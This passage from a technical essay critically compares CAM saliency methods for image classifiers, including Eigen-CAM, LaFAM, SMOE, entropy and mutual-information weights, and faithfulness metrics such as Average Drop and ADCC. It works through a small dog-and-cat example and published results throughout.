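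With centring, both versions contain positive and negative weights, so neither is the natural choice. The reversed map in the example is (2.58, 1.75, 1.75, −6.08). After ReLU, it is brightest on the dog and black on the cat, although neither the image nor the network has changed.

Gitpedia's *Pytorch grad cam*, a page about a software library of CAM methods, lists a variant called SegEigenCAM that corrects the sign. SegEigenCAM also multiplies the activations by the size of their gradients before the decomposition, so its weights are external.

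### Other decompositions

Bouayed and colleagues object to the way Eigen-CAM flattens the grid into a list of positions. They argue that flattening mixes height with width, disrupts the spatial relationships in the maps and so makes the weight vector less accurate. Their Tucker Saliency Map keeps the activations in a three-dimensional block $\mathcal F$, of channels by height by width, and decomposes it as

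$$\mathcal F = \mathcal C \times_1 \mathbf U^{(1)} \times_2 \mathbf U^{(2)} \times_3 \mathbf U^{(3)}$$

The three matrices contain patterns across channels, rows and columns, and the core $\mathcal C$ records how strongly each combination of patterns occurs. Each symbol $\times_i$ stands for multiplication along one dimension. The first column of $\mathbf U^{(1)}$ supplies the channel weights $w_k$, and the saliency map is

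$$L = \mathrm{norm}\Big(\Big|\sum_k w_k A_k\Big|\Big)$$

The argument about flattening is weaker than it looks. Eigen-CAM's weights depend on the activation maps only through one sum for each pair of channels:

$$G_{jk} = \sum_{x,y} A_j(x,y)\,A_k(x,y)$$

The vector $\mathbf v_1$ is the leading eigenvector of $\mathbf G$. Reordering the positions does not change the sums in $\mathbf G$, so flattening loses no information that the weights depend on. If $\mathbf U^{(2)}$ and $\mathbf U^{(3)}$ are full square matrices, as Bouayed and colleagues write them, the standard algorithms for the Tucker decomposition return the same first channel vector as Eigen-CAM without centring, up to sign.

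The two vectors can differ if the decomposition keeps fewer row and column patterns than the grid has rows and columns, because this simplifies the maps before the weights are computed. They can also differ if only one of the methods centres the data. Bouayed and colleagues report that the first Tucker vector captures a larger share of the variation than Eigen-CAM's on most of the networks they tested. Their implementation therefore probably differs from the full decomposition in some way like these, and that difference, rather than avoiding flattening, would explain any gain.

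Taking the absolute value has a clearer benefit, because the arbitrary sign then no longer matters. But Bouayed and colleagues chose it over ReLU because later layers may multiply an activation by a negative number. In the centred example, taking the absolute value gives the dog's corner a rescaled brightness of 0.19 instead of 0.

A single component still leaves out most of an image's content. In the example without centring, the second component gives the map (4.12, 0.27, 0.27, −0.10), which highlights the dog that the first component missed. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin show two photographs in which the first and second components highlight different categories. Bouayed and colleagues offer versions of Eigen-CAM and of their own method that combine all the singular vectors.

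*GFR-CAM* (Safavigerdini, Yaghooti and colleagues, 2025) produces a sequence of maps instead. It uses Gram-Schmidt orthogonalization, which removes from each new component whatever the earlier ones already contain. Eshghi and colleagues note that the later maps can reveal secondary objects or parts. This is useful for finding out what a layer has detected. But the order of the maps comes from the activations, so it provides little information about a particular class, and a reader has to decide by eye which map goes with which object.

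*KPCA-CAM* (2024) replaces ordinary principal component analysis with the kernel version, which can capture non-linear patterns. Kernel analysis scores each position by how similar its activations are to those at other positions. The map is still self-derived, but it generally can't be written as a weighted sum with one weight per channel.

### A statistic at each location

The SMOE scale also works without a separate weight for each channel. Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland (2019), in *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI*, take the column of values $x_1, \dots, x_K$ that the channels have at one position and compute

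$$S = \mu\Big(\log_2\mu - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log_2 x_k\Big)$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the column. They add one millionth to each value so that the logarithm of zero never occurs. The bracket is zero when all channels have the same value and grows as the values become more unequal. A column of (2, 2, 2) scores 0, while (6, 0, 0), with the same mean, scores about 27. Mundhenk and colleagues assume that informative activations form a sparse pattern with strong peaks, and the formula rewards exactly that.

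Since $\mu$ is LaFAM's average, the SMOE scale is that average multiplied by a factor for each location. In the dog and cat picture, the factor is 6.7 for the dog, 7.2 for the cat and 11.7 for the empty corners, where only the uniform channel is active. The resulting map is (11.2, 3.9, 3.9, 21.7). The cat is again the brightest, and the dog rescales to a brightness of 0.41.

SMOE stands for "saliency map order equivalent". The formula is a shortcut for estimating the scale parameter of a gamma distribution, and Mundhenk and colleagues derived it to rank locations in the same order as the slower estimate. A test that masks the top 10% of pixels would therefore give the same result for both.

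The full method computes a map at the end of each scale in the network. ResNet-50 has five scales, from 112 × 112 down to 7 × 7. The method rescales the maps' values, enlarges the maps and takes a weighted average. Mundhenk and colleagues expect later layers to be more accurate because they have discarded more irrelevant information. The layer weights are a further choice and do not come from the image's activations.

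Mundhenk and colleagues compared nine such statistics by masking images according to each map, retraining ResNet-50 on the masked images and measuring its accuracy. Averaged over three data sets, the SMOE scale scored 1.40 and the plain standard deviation across channels scored 1.36. Measures based on the mean activation ranked near the bottom. This counts somewhat against LaFAM's rule, but the network can learn new cues during retraining, so the scores do not directly measure what the original network used.

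### Entropy weights

Entropy measures how unpredictable a set of values is. Boketsu-Boulu and Rouhafzay, in *Enhancing Explainability in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Entropy-Based Class Activation Maps*, describe it as a measure of "disorder" in an activation map and use it as the channel weight:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \mathrm{entropy}(A_k)\,A_k\Big)$$

They call this Feature Entropy-CAM. A second version, Grad Entropy-CAM, uses the entropy of the gradients, so its weights are external.

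The formula does not specify how to turn a grid of activations into the probabilities that entropy requires, and the choice can reverse the result. One option is to count how often each value occurs. In the dog and cat channels, three cells share one value and the fourth differs, which gives each channel an entropy of 0.81 bits. The uniform channel has an entropy of 0. The heatmap is then (3.2, 0, 0, 6.5).

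The other option is to divide each map by its total and treat the results as probabilities over positions. The dog and cat channels now have an entropy of 0, because each is active at only one position, while the uniform channel has the maximum of 2 bits. The heatmap becomes (2, 2, 2, 2), which doesn't highlight any position over the others.

Even with the first option, it is unclear why a varied map should matter more to a class score. A channel that responds erratically across the background can have higher entropy than one that responds cleanly to a dog's face. Boketsu-Boulu and Rouhafzay support their method with a visual comparison of heatmaps for eight pictures. The entropy maps cover more of the objects, which is a claim about appearance and localization.

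### Mutual information with the image

MI CAM is a borderline case. Iyer, Iyer and P (2025), in *MI CAM*, weight each activation map by its mutual information with the input image. They enlarge the map to the size of the image, convert the image to greyscale and pair the two pixel by pixel. The weight is

$$\alpha_k = \sum_{a,x} P(a,x)\log\frac{P(a,x)}{P(a)P(x)}$$

where $a$ runs over the activation values and $x$ over the grey levels. The weight is zero if knowing a pixel's grey level reveals nothing about the activation there, and it is high if one largely determines the other.

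These weights are technically external, since the grey levels come from outside the activation maps. But they use nothing from the head, so MI CAM, like the self-derived methods, produces the same map for every class.

The grey levels can change the heatmap even if the activations stay the same. Suppose the dog's corner of the example is black and the other three corners are white. The weights are 0.81 bits for the dog channel, 0.12 for the cat channel and 0 for the uniform channel, and the map is (3.2, 0, 0, 1.0). If only the cat's corner is black, the map is (0.5, 0, 0, 6.5). In a real network, a change of colour would usually alter the activations too. The example shows only that grey levels directly influence MI CAM's weights, whether or not they affect the class score. A red bird on green leaves of the same grey level would cause the opposite problem, because the bird couldn't be located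 by brightness.

Iyer and colleagues describe their maps as causal explanations. They define the causal effect of an activation map as the change in the output when the map is set to a given value, which is close to what Ablation-CAM measures. But they compute their weights without intervening on the maps in this way. To support the causal claim, they altered some pixels of the input and found large changes in the mutual information weights. This confirms that the weights depend on the image, but it doesn't show that they measure each map's effect on the output.

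Iyer and colleagues also argue that the last convolutional layer contains everything from earlier layers that bears on the prediction. This is true of a network without connections that bypass the layer. It is a reason to use that layer, but not a way to tell which of its channels the head relies on. They themselves say that MI CAM highlights any sufficiently informative object, regardless of what it contributes to the class score.

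### Networks without classes

The practical case for self-derived weights is stronger than the theoretical one. They need no label, backward pass or repeated runs. Mundhenk and colleagues compute their maps during the ordinary forward pass. They had in mind mobile devices and large satellite images, where there may be too little memory to store what a full backward pass requires.

The saving over other CAM methods is smaller, because Grad-CAM needs only a partial backward pass and the original CAM needs none. So for a pooled network with a classifier, computing the exact weights takes about as little computation as averaging the maps.

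Many networks, however, have no classifier and so no class score to differentiate. Self-supervised encoders such as SimCLR and SwAV, for example, learn from unlabelled images and output an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) applies Grad-CAM and Eigen-CAM to encoders trained with labels, but only to bring the embeddings of same-class images closer together. Grad-CAM needed an additional linear classifier, while Eigen-CAM worked unchanged. However, the study had to leave Eigen-CAM out of its test of whether maps differ between classes.

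Karjauv and Albayrak tested LaFAM on SimCLR and SwAV against RELAX, which covers the image with random masks and weights each mask by how similar the masked image's embedding is to the original's. RELAX used 2,048 masks per image, while LaFAM used one forward pass. On 11,294 ImageNet images, LaFAM's pointing-game score was 92.14% for SimCLR and 89.90% for SwAV, compared with 88.29% and 85.47% for RELAX. LaFAM also did better on the other five measures.

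Those measures give higher scores to heatmaps that overlap human-drawn masks or are concentrated, but none tests whether the embedding depends on the highlighted area. Karjauv and Albayrak also discarded masks with more than one class, which removed many of the scenes in which a method without class information could highlight the wrong object.

In their own tests of self-supervised networks, Bouayed and colleagues measure the saliency maps' overlap with masks, but also how the maps affect a later classification task and how well they allow the original embedding to be reproduced. The last measure is the closest equivalent to faithfulness for an encoder, since the embedding is its output.

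External weights can also be used for encoders without classes. RELAX computes its weights from the embedding, and Eshghi and colleagues describe FAM, a gradient-based method that explains which regions contribute to the feature vector. DiffCAM also works on such encoders. Self-derived weights take the least computation and don't require choosing which part of the output to explain, but their maps may highlight areas that have little effect on the embedding.

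### Eigen-CAM's original tests

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin tested Eigen-CAM mainly on object localization, using the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and five pre-trained networks. For each image, they kept the heatmap values above a threshold of 5% to 15% of the maximum, depending on the network, and drew a box around the largest remaining region. The table gives the error percentages for three of the six methods they compared.

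| Network | Original CAM | Grad-CAM | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.19 | 71.16 | 53.02 |
| VGG-16 | 57.20 | 56.51 | 47.67 |
| DenseNet-121 | 55.37 | 75.29 | 55.07 |
| GoogLeNet | 60.09 | 74.26 | 46.28 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.34 | 64.84 | 55.26 |

Eigen-CAM had the lowest error on four of the networks, and its lead over the best competing method reached 12 points on AlexNet. On ResNet-101, the original CAM had an error 7 points lower than Eigen-CAM's.

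The figures are hard to compare. Original CAM and Grad-CAM should produce the same map at the last layer of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-101, yet their errors differ by 20 and 16 points. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin took the results for original CAM from an earlier paper but not those for Grad-CAM, so differences in procedure may account for the gap.

According to the Eigen-CAM paper, the results for the earlier methods cover only correct predictions, while Eigen-CAM's cover the whole validation set. If the earlier results follow the usual ImageNet rule, a box counts only when the predicted class is also right. VGG-16 misclassifies about 30% of the images, so about 30 points of Grad-CAM's error would come from misclassifications, which did not count against Eigen-CAM. In that case, Grad-CAM found the object in about 62% of the images that VGG-16 classified correctly, and Eigen-CAM found it in 52%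 of all images. Objects may be easier to locate in correctly classified images, so these figures do not settle which method was better.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin say Eigen-CAM has the advantage of not depending on the classifier being right. They argue that methods like Grad-CAM assume a perfectly accurate network and produce wrong or distorted maps when it makes a mistake. In one of their examples, VGG-16 gives "dogsled" a probability of 54% and "collie" 13%, and Eigen-CAM highlights the collie. Karjauv and Albayrak make a similar argument for LaFAM, using images that ResNet-50 misclassified.

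Such a map suggests that the network detected the collie and that the error arose in the head. But someone who asks why the network predicted "dogsled" needs to see what supported that prediction, even if it is the wrong part of the picture. Omae and Takahashi (2025) write in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers in Convolutional Neural Networks* that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

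In the second test, Bany Muhammad and Yeasin added adversarial noise using DeepFool, which searches for a small change to the pixels that alters the predicted class. They show two images classified by VGG-16. The maps from Grad-CAM and a third method changed after the attack, while Eigen-CAM's stayed almost identical and remained on the object. They infer that the noise mainly affects the fully connected layers and not the features.

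Two images are very little evidence, and the inference doesn't hold in general. In the dog and cat example, raising the dog channel's activation from 4 to 5 raises the dog score from 1 to 1.5 and lowers the cat score from 1.5 to 1.375, so the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog". Only the features have changed, not the head. Original CAM's map for the predicted class moves from the cat to the dog, while Eigen-CAM's map goes from (0.17, 0.13, 0.13, 8.06) to (0.21, 0.13, 0.13, 8.06) and still shows the cat.

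## Whether external weights add noise and self-derived weights avoid it

In the last example, a small change in the activations switched the prediction from "cat" to "dog", but Eigen-CAM's map still highlighted the cat. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin call this kind of stability "robustness", but it is a strength only if the cat was still the correct region to highlight.

### The argument in four steps

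Several papers contribute to the case against external weights. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Weights from outside the activation maps carry information unrelated to the evidence in the image.
2. This information distorts the heatmap.
3. Weights computed from the activation maps do not carry it.
4. A heatmap with self-derived weights is therefore more faithful.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin come closest to arguing both that external weights add noise and that self-derived weights avoid it. They write that gradients are "noisy by nature", that Grad-CAM favours large gradients even when channels are redundant, and that backpropagated weights work only if the classification is correct. Bouayed and colleagues call gradient information "inherently noisy" and think weights should come from the direction of highest variance. Karjauv and Albayrak average the raw activation maps because they think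 the maps already contain the essential semantic and spatial information.

The complaint about fixed weights has less support. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* makes it in a review of earlier work, hedged with "may", and the paper itself is about generating altered images. The remark also confuses Grad-CAM's weights with those of the original CAM. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin make a smaller mistake when they write that Grad-CAM uses only positive gradients, which is true of Grad-CAM++ but not of Grad-CAM.

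### Noise and bias are different faults

Let $T$ be the map that a chosen test of dependence would give, for example the fall in the class score when we remove each location. Let $L_u$ be the map that a method produces, where $u$ stands for something that varies without affecting what the output depends on, such as an imperceptible change to the pixels or the random choice of masks. If $\bar L$ is the average of $L_u$ over this variation, then

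$$L_u - T = (L_u - \bar L) + (\bar L - T)$$

The difference $L_u - \bar L$ is noise, and $\bar L - T$ is bias. The average squared error is the sum of the two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert L_u - T\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert L_u - \bar L\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar L - T\rVert^2$$

Stability in a saliency map is desirable only when the image changes in ways that leave the evidence for the model's output intact. A heatmap that was the same grey square for every image would have no noise but could have an enormous bias. The DeepFool attack in the Eigen-CAM paper changed the predicted class, so a map that stayed the same under the attack was not shown to be less noisy. A proper test would alter the image without changing the prediction. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* describes earlier work that did this with imperceptible changes and obtained different saliency maps.

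Whether weights are biased also depends on what the map is meant to match, and some papers judge it against the object rather than the network's output. *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well* (2023) compares the ten largest classifier weights for "bird" with the ten strongest features at a bird's head and at its tail. Eight of the ten match the head and only two match the tail, and the paper concludes that the weights are biased towards the head. That is true if the goal is to outline the whole bird. But if the network recognizes birds mainly by their heads, a faithful map should be bright on the head and dim on the tail, and brightening the tail would bias the map relative to the output.

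### What the outside sources add

Classifier weights are the same for every image, so they cannot add noise. The gradients at the last layer of a pooled network cannot add noise either, so it is wrong to call them "noisy by nature". The only remaining source of bias in these weights is the additive shift that softmax permits.

The claim that external weights add noise is stronger for deeper heads, where gradients vary with the image and can saturate. Omae and Takahashi note that a slight change in the input can sometimes change a gradient-based map a lot, and they point to SmoothGrad as a remedy, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. Averaging reduces noise but not bias, so it doesn't correct a gradient that is zero because the score has saturated, or stop Grad-CAM from counting gradients in cells where the channel is inactive. Masks introduce other errors because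 they give the network unusual inputs. The claim applies most strongly to reference images, since a different set can change the map while the network's output stays the same.

The objection about incorrect predictions is separate from both faults. Bouayed and colleagues argue that label-dependent methods assume the most probable class is the true one, but Grad-CAM's formula uses a class, $c$, that the user chooses, and doesn't contain the true label. For the picture that VGG-16 labelled "dogsled", a user who suspects that the network also detected the collie can request a "collie" map.

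### What the activation maps add themselves

Self-derived weights avoid gradient noise and unusual inputs. Whether they also avoid irrelevant information depends on what the activation maps contain. The argument that they do assumes that training smooths out the features a network does not need.

Kim and colleagues found signs of the opposite. They took 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images and erased activations at intermediate layers, either on the object or in the background. Erasing the object's activations reduced the correct class's lead over its nearest rival more, so the object mattered more to the decision. Yet the network's filters seemed to keep or drop background and object features at about the same rate. They based this last observation on looking at feature maps and left quantifying it for future work.

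Their explanation of noisy pixel gradients further weakens the argument. In a ReLU network, a pixel can have a non-zero gradient only if every layer has at least one active unit at the corresponding location. If irrelevant pixels have non-zero gradients, irrelevant features are also active in the activation maps. A gradient weight can be close to zero for a channel that has little effect on the head's output, whereas an average of the activation maps includes that channel without reducing its contribution.

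The size of the activations is a further source of bias. In the LaFAM example, making the dog channel's activations four times as large and its classifier weights a quarter as large changed the map but not the class scores. We can rescale any channel in a ReLU network without changing the scores by multiplying its filter and constant term by a positive number $s$ and dividing the head's weights for it by $s$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(sz) = s\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM, like original CAM, still produce the same map, but self-derived maps generally change. After the fourfold change, Eigen-CAM's map of the dog and cat goes from (0.17, 0.13, 0.13, 8.06) to (16.03, 0.06, 0.06, 0.08), so it highlights the dog instead of the cat.

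Some external methods also have this fault. Scaling up a channel does not change its weight in Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM, but both methods then multiply that weight by the larger activations. This fits Sahar and colleagues' warning that Score-CAM may emphasize regions that are highly activated but irrelevant to the class.

*Decom--CAM* (2023) treats a small weight on a large activation as an error caused by vanishing gradients. Sometimes it is, as with the saturated dog channel, whose removal would lower the score from 3 to 0. But a small weight is correct if the channel doesn't affect the head's output. The activation looks the same in both cases, so we have to examine the head to tell them apart.

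### One map for every head

The main objection to self-derived weights is that they don't depend on the network's head, the part after the target layer. If two networks share the layers up to the target layer, $g$, but have different heads, $h_1$ and $h_2$, they produce the same activation maps $A = g(X)$ for an image $X$. A self-derived method computes its weights, and therefore its map $L$, from $A$ alone, so it returns the same $L$ for both networks.

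Now let $T_1$ and $T_2$ be the maps of what each network's output depends on. For any measure of distance $d$ that obeys the triangle inequality,

$$d(L, T_1) + d(L, T_2) \ge d(T_1, T_2)$$

The map's error must therefore be at least half the distance between $T_1$ and $T_2$ for at least one network. The proof does not depend on how the method computes its weights, so a better decomposition of the activations cannot lower this minimum.

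Networks that share their feature layers are common. Oh and Noh, for example, built such a pair by freezing a trained network and giving it a second head. The proof also applies to two classes in one network, with $h_1$ and $h_2$ as the functions that compute their scores.

We can check this on the dog and cat by setting one location to zero in all three channels and recomputing the scores with the pooled head:

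| Location removed | Dog score | Cat score | Eigen-CAM brightness there |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | |
| Top left | −1 | 2 | 0.005 |
| Top right | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

Removing the bottom right, the brightest location in Eigen-CAM's map, lowers the cat score by 2 and raises the dog score from 1 to 2. The map is therefore a good explanation of "cat", the predicted class, but a bad explanation of "dog", and the location that supports "dog" is almost black. Original CAM's maps, (8, 0, 0, −4) for "dog" and (−2, 0, 0, 8) for "cat", are exactly four times the changes in the table. *CAManim* (2023) reports the same failure on a photograph, where Eigen-CAM highlighted the dog when the target class was "cat".

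Eigen-CAM's map may also fail to match the predicted class. If only the dog channel's weight for "dog" in the head is raised, from 2 to 3, the dog score becomes 2, the cat score stays at 1.5, and the prediction changes to "dog". The map still shows the cat, even though removing the cat would now raise the dog score from 2 to 3.

*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* comes close to testing the proof on a real network. Its classifier is a VGG-16 with 14 × 14 activation maps. The head's weights for the bottom nine rows are fixed at zero, so the classifier cannot see a strip covering the bottom 24% of the image. Each test picture contains two animals of the same species, one in the invisible strip and one above it. The paper measures the Euclidean norm of the heatmap within the strip as a percentage of the whole heatmap's norm, using 100 pictures spliced from photographs and 100 generated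 ones.

| Method | Spliced pictures | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A uniformly bright map would score about 49, so on average Eigen-CAM gave the invisible strip at least as much weight as its share of the image area. The external methods did better, but all except HiResCAM were still wrong, because they use a single weight that brightens the whole channel, including rows that the head never uses. That error comes from having too little information about the head. HiResCAM scored perfectly, but its maps are blank over 61% of the image, and much of that area can affect the output.

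### Where self-derived maps may still be good enough

A defender of self-derived weights could answer that external weights often fail to separate classes too. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) made maps for the two most likely classes of each image and measured the overlap between their brightest 5% of pixels, which would be 100% for any class-agnostic method. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%. Most of the five established CAM methods failed on four convolutional networks and two data sets.

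Maps for two classes can correctly overlap. The two most likely classes are often similar, and a network that recognizes both terriers and poodles by their faces should highlight the face in both maps. Low overlap also doesn't prove that a map is faithful. Williamson and colleagues remove from a class's gradient the component along the average gradient of the classes it is most often confused with. In the running example, with "cat" as the only such class, this changes the dog weights from (2, −0.5, 0) to (1.4, 0.7, 0), and the dog map becomes (5.6, 0, 0, 5.6), as bright on the cat as on the dog. The projection removes evidence against "dog" rather than evidence the classes share, because the two gradients point in largely opposite directions here.

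The best practical defence of self-derived maps is that many pictures show one dominant object. *CAManim* finds that Eigen-CAM performs well on such pictures, but that users have to choose the right component by hand when a picture contains several classes. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* cites the Eigen-CAM paper as showing that the maps closely match the predicted class, but both misclassified pictures in the Eigen-CAM paper suggest otherwise. One is the dogsled with the collie. In the other, VGG-16's top prediction was "stole", at 15%, but Bany Muhammad and Yeasin report that the map highlighted features of a Windsor tie, the third prediction, at 6%.

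The match is likely when the predicted object also dominates the activations. Sahar and colleagues warn that Eigen-CAM can instead highlight structures that dominate the whole image. Even when the map highlights the only object, it cannot show whether the head relied on the object or on its surroundings. Karjauv and Albayrak observe that LaFAM's maps look very similar to Grad-CAM's on their example pictures, but we would have to compute the Grad-CAM map as well to check whether the two agree on a new picture.

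The defence is much stronger for an encoder that outputs the pooled activations as its embedding. There is then no head for the map to overlook. Removing a location changes the embedding by that location's column of activations divided by the number of cells, so the size of the change is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sqrt{\sum_k A_k(x,y)^2}$$

This quantity uses only the activations, and by this test it is an exactly faithful map. In the example, it is 1.03 for the dog's corner, 2.02 for the cat's and 0.25 for each empty corner. Large activations should count for more here because they move the embedding further. Eigen-CAM is still misleading because it makes the dog almost invisible, even though removing the dog changes the embedding half as much as removing the cat. If further layers turn the activations into the embedding, the proof about heads applies again.

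External weights also pose a problem for encoders, which are often trained with a contrastive loss. Bouayed and colleagues point out that the gradients of this loss depend on the batch size and the image transformations used. Those choices have nothing to do with the image, so the original complaint about external weights applies here.

When a classifier's gradients are unreliable, self-derived weights could produce a more accurate map, because a biased map can have a smaller total error than a very noisy one. This could happen with a deep head or an early target layer. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* notes from earlier work that someone can even fine-tune a network to make its Grad-CAM maps misleading. But bad gradients are a reason to try other ways of getting the head's information before discarding it. Removing channels, integrating gradients along a path and averaging over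 noisy copies all keep the map connected to the class score.

### Randomizing the head

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, test which parts of a network a map depends on by replacing trained parameters with random numbers and comparing the new map with the old one. In the cascading version, they start at the output layer and work down until the whole network is random. In another version, they randomize one layer at a time and leave the rest intact. They reason that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the network that do not affect its maps, and that a method is unsuitable for any task that depends on something it is invariant to.

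Adebayo and colleagues ran the cascading test on Inception-v3, in 17 stages, and on smaller networks. They judged that Grad-CAM passed because its maps changed. Guided backpropagation, a pixel-gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back, failed because its maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random. The verdict on Grad-CAM depends partly on the measure, since by one measure of visual similarity its maps on Inception-v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

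Randomizing only the head makes the predictions no better than chance but leaves a self-derived map unchanged, as it did with DiffCAM's map. Suppose the random weights for "dog" are (0, 0, 1). The dog score now comes equally from all four locations, and original CAM's map becomes (1, 1, 1, 1), while Eigen-CAM's map still shows the cat.

When the test also randomizes the convolutional layers, the activations change, and so does the self-derived map. Eigen-CAM could therefore pass a test that compares only a trained network with a completely random one, despite its invariance to the head. The second test by Adebayo and colleagues has the same limitation. It trains a network on shuffled labels, which changes both the features and the head, so a changed map could be a response to either.

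Passing the test is also weak evidence for external weights, because a method that drew new random channel weights for every head would produce a different map each time and pass. The test can, however, rule out a method for a particular purpose. A map that ignores the head is no less useful for finding faults in the convolutional layers, but it would look the same before and after someone repaired a fault in the classifier layer.

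## How faithfulness is scored, and which weights each score favours

Randomizing a network can rule out a method for some purposes, but it can't rank two methods that both pass. To rank them, researchers hide or reveal parts of the image according to each heatmap and measure how the network's confidence changes. Some of these tests closely resemble how certain methods compute their weights, which gives those methods an advantage.

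### Scores from one masked image

Average Drop, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced together with Grad-CAM++, has a companion called Increase in Confidence. If $Y_i$ is the network's confidence in the class for image $i$, and $O_i$ is its confidence for the image multiplied by the heatmap, then over $N$ images

$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \mathrm{IC} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \mathbf 1[O_i > Y_i]$$

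A good map has a low Average Drop and a high Increase in Confidence. The second measure counts a rise of 0.001 the same as a rise of 0.5. The paper on Opti-CAM therefore proposed Average Gain, which divides the rise by the largest rise possible:

$$\mathrm{AG} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_i \frac{\max(0,\,O_i - Y_i)}{1 - Y_i}$$

Suppose masking changes the confidence from 0.8 to 0.4 for one image and from 0.5 to 0.6 for a second, and leaves it at 0.9 for a third. Confidence falls by 50% for the first image and doesn't fall for the others, so the Average Drop is 16.7%. It rises only for the second image, one of three, so the Increase in Confidence is 33.3%. That rise is 0.1 out of a possible 0.5, or 20%, so the Average Gain over the three images is 6.7%.

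Opti-CAM has an advantage on these measures because it maximizes the class score $S_c(X \circ L)$ of the image masked by the finished heatmap $L$, and Average Drop uses the probability $P_c(X \circ L)$ of the same masked image. Score-CAM has a smaller advantage because it masks the image with one activation map at a time rather than with the finished heatmap. For either method, a low Average Drop partly confirms that the procedure worked as designed, and is weaker evidence that the weights describe the original prediction better than gradients do.

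Broad maps also tend to get better Average Drop scores, whatever the source of their weights. For example, taking the square root of every brightness value in a heatmap raises a cell at 0.25 to 0.5 but keeps the cells in the same order. The new map hides less of the image, so its Average Drop will usually be lower. Plain averaging can benefit in this way because no channel subtracts brightness from the map.

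Results from Poppi and colleagues on ResNet-50 fit this explanation. At the network's last layer, Grad-CAM's map before ReLU divides the class score exactly, yet Grad-CAM had the worst Average Drop of the methods they tested, at 32.99%, compared with 12.82% for Grad-CAM++ and 8.61% for Score-CAM. Its maps also averaged only 22% of maximum brightness, about half the 44% for Grad-CAM++ and 42% for Score-CAM.

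### Fake-CAM and the response to it

Poppi and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2021 with Fake-CAM, a map that is 0 at the top-left pixel and 1 everywhere else. They describe it as giving every activation map the same weight, $1/K$ for $K$ channels, at every position but one. Taken literally, that would produce the average of the activation maps, as in LaFAM. But the Fake-CAM they tested had an average brightness of 100%, so it didn't use the activations.

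The table gives their results for VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in per cent.

| Map | Average Drop (lower is better) | Increase in Confidence (higher is better) | Coherency (higher is better) | Complexity (lower is better) | ADCC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
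| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM has almost no Average Drop because it hides only a small corner of the image. Hiding that corner slightly raises or lowers the confidence, and Increase in Confidence counts every rise in full, however small, so a meaningless map can score nearly 50%. Such a map would have an Average Gain close to zero. In Poppi and colleagues' results, Fake-CAM beat the real methods on Average Drop for all six networks tested, but Score-CAM had a higher Increase in Confidence on ResNet-101 and ResNeXt-101, although they write that Fake-CAM won on both measures for every network.

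Their remedy, ADCC, combines Average Drop with two other quantities. Coherency is the correlation between a heatmap and the heatmap that the same method makes from the masked image, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity is the heatmap's average brightness. ADCC is the harmonic mean of three terms:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

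For Score-CAM on VGG-16, the terms are 0.938, 0.797 and 0.739, and their harmonic mean is 0.817. A harmonic mean is close to zero whenever one of its terms is, so Fake-CAM's complexity of 100% reduces its score to almost zero.

ADCC favours compact, stable maps. On ResNeXt-50, Grad-CAM scored 76.09 and Score-CAM 75.38, although Grad-CAM's Average Drop was 28.06% and Score-CAM's only 7.20%. Grad-CAM's smaller, dimmer map made up for its greater loss of confidence. Coherency is perfect for any map that never changes. If a method always highlighted the same patch in the middle of the picture, with a complexity of 20%, and subjects were centred well enough to keep the Average Drop to 30%, its ADCC would be 81.6. ADCC penalises a map that is bright everywhere, but it could still be high for an uninformative map that is small and stable.

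### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion use only the order of the pixels, so making a map broader without changing the order doesn't help. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and deletion from the full one, and both go from the brightest pixel in the heatmap to the darkest. With $d$ pixels,

$$\mathrm{Ins}_c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} P_c(\text{top } i \text{ restored}), \qquad \mathrm{Del}_c = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} P_c(\text{top } i \text{ removed})$$

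Each score is approximately the area under a curve of confidence. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

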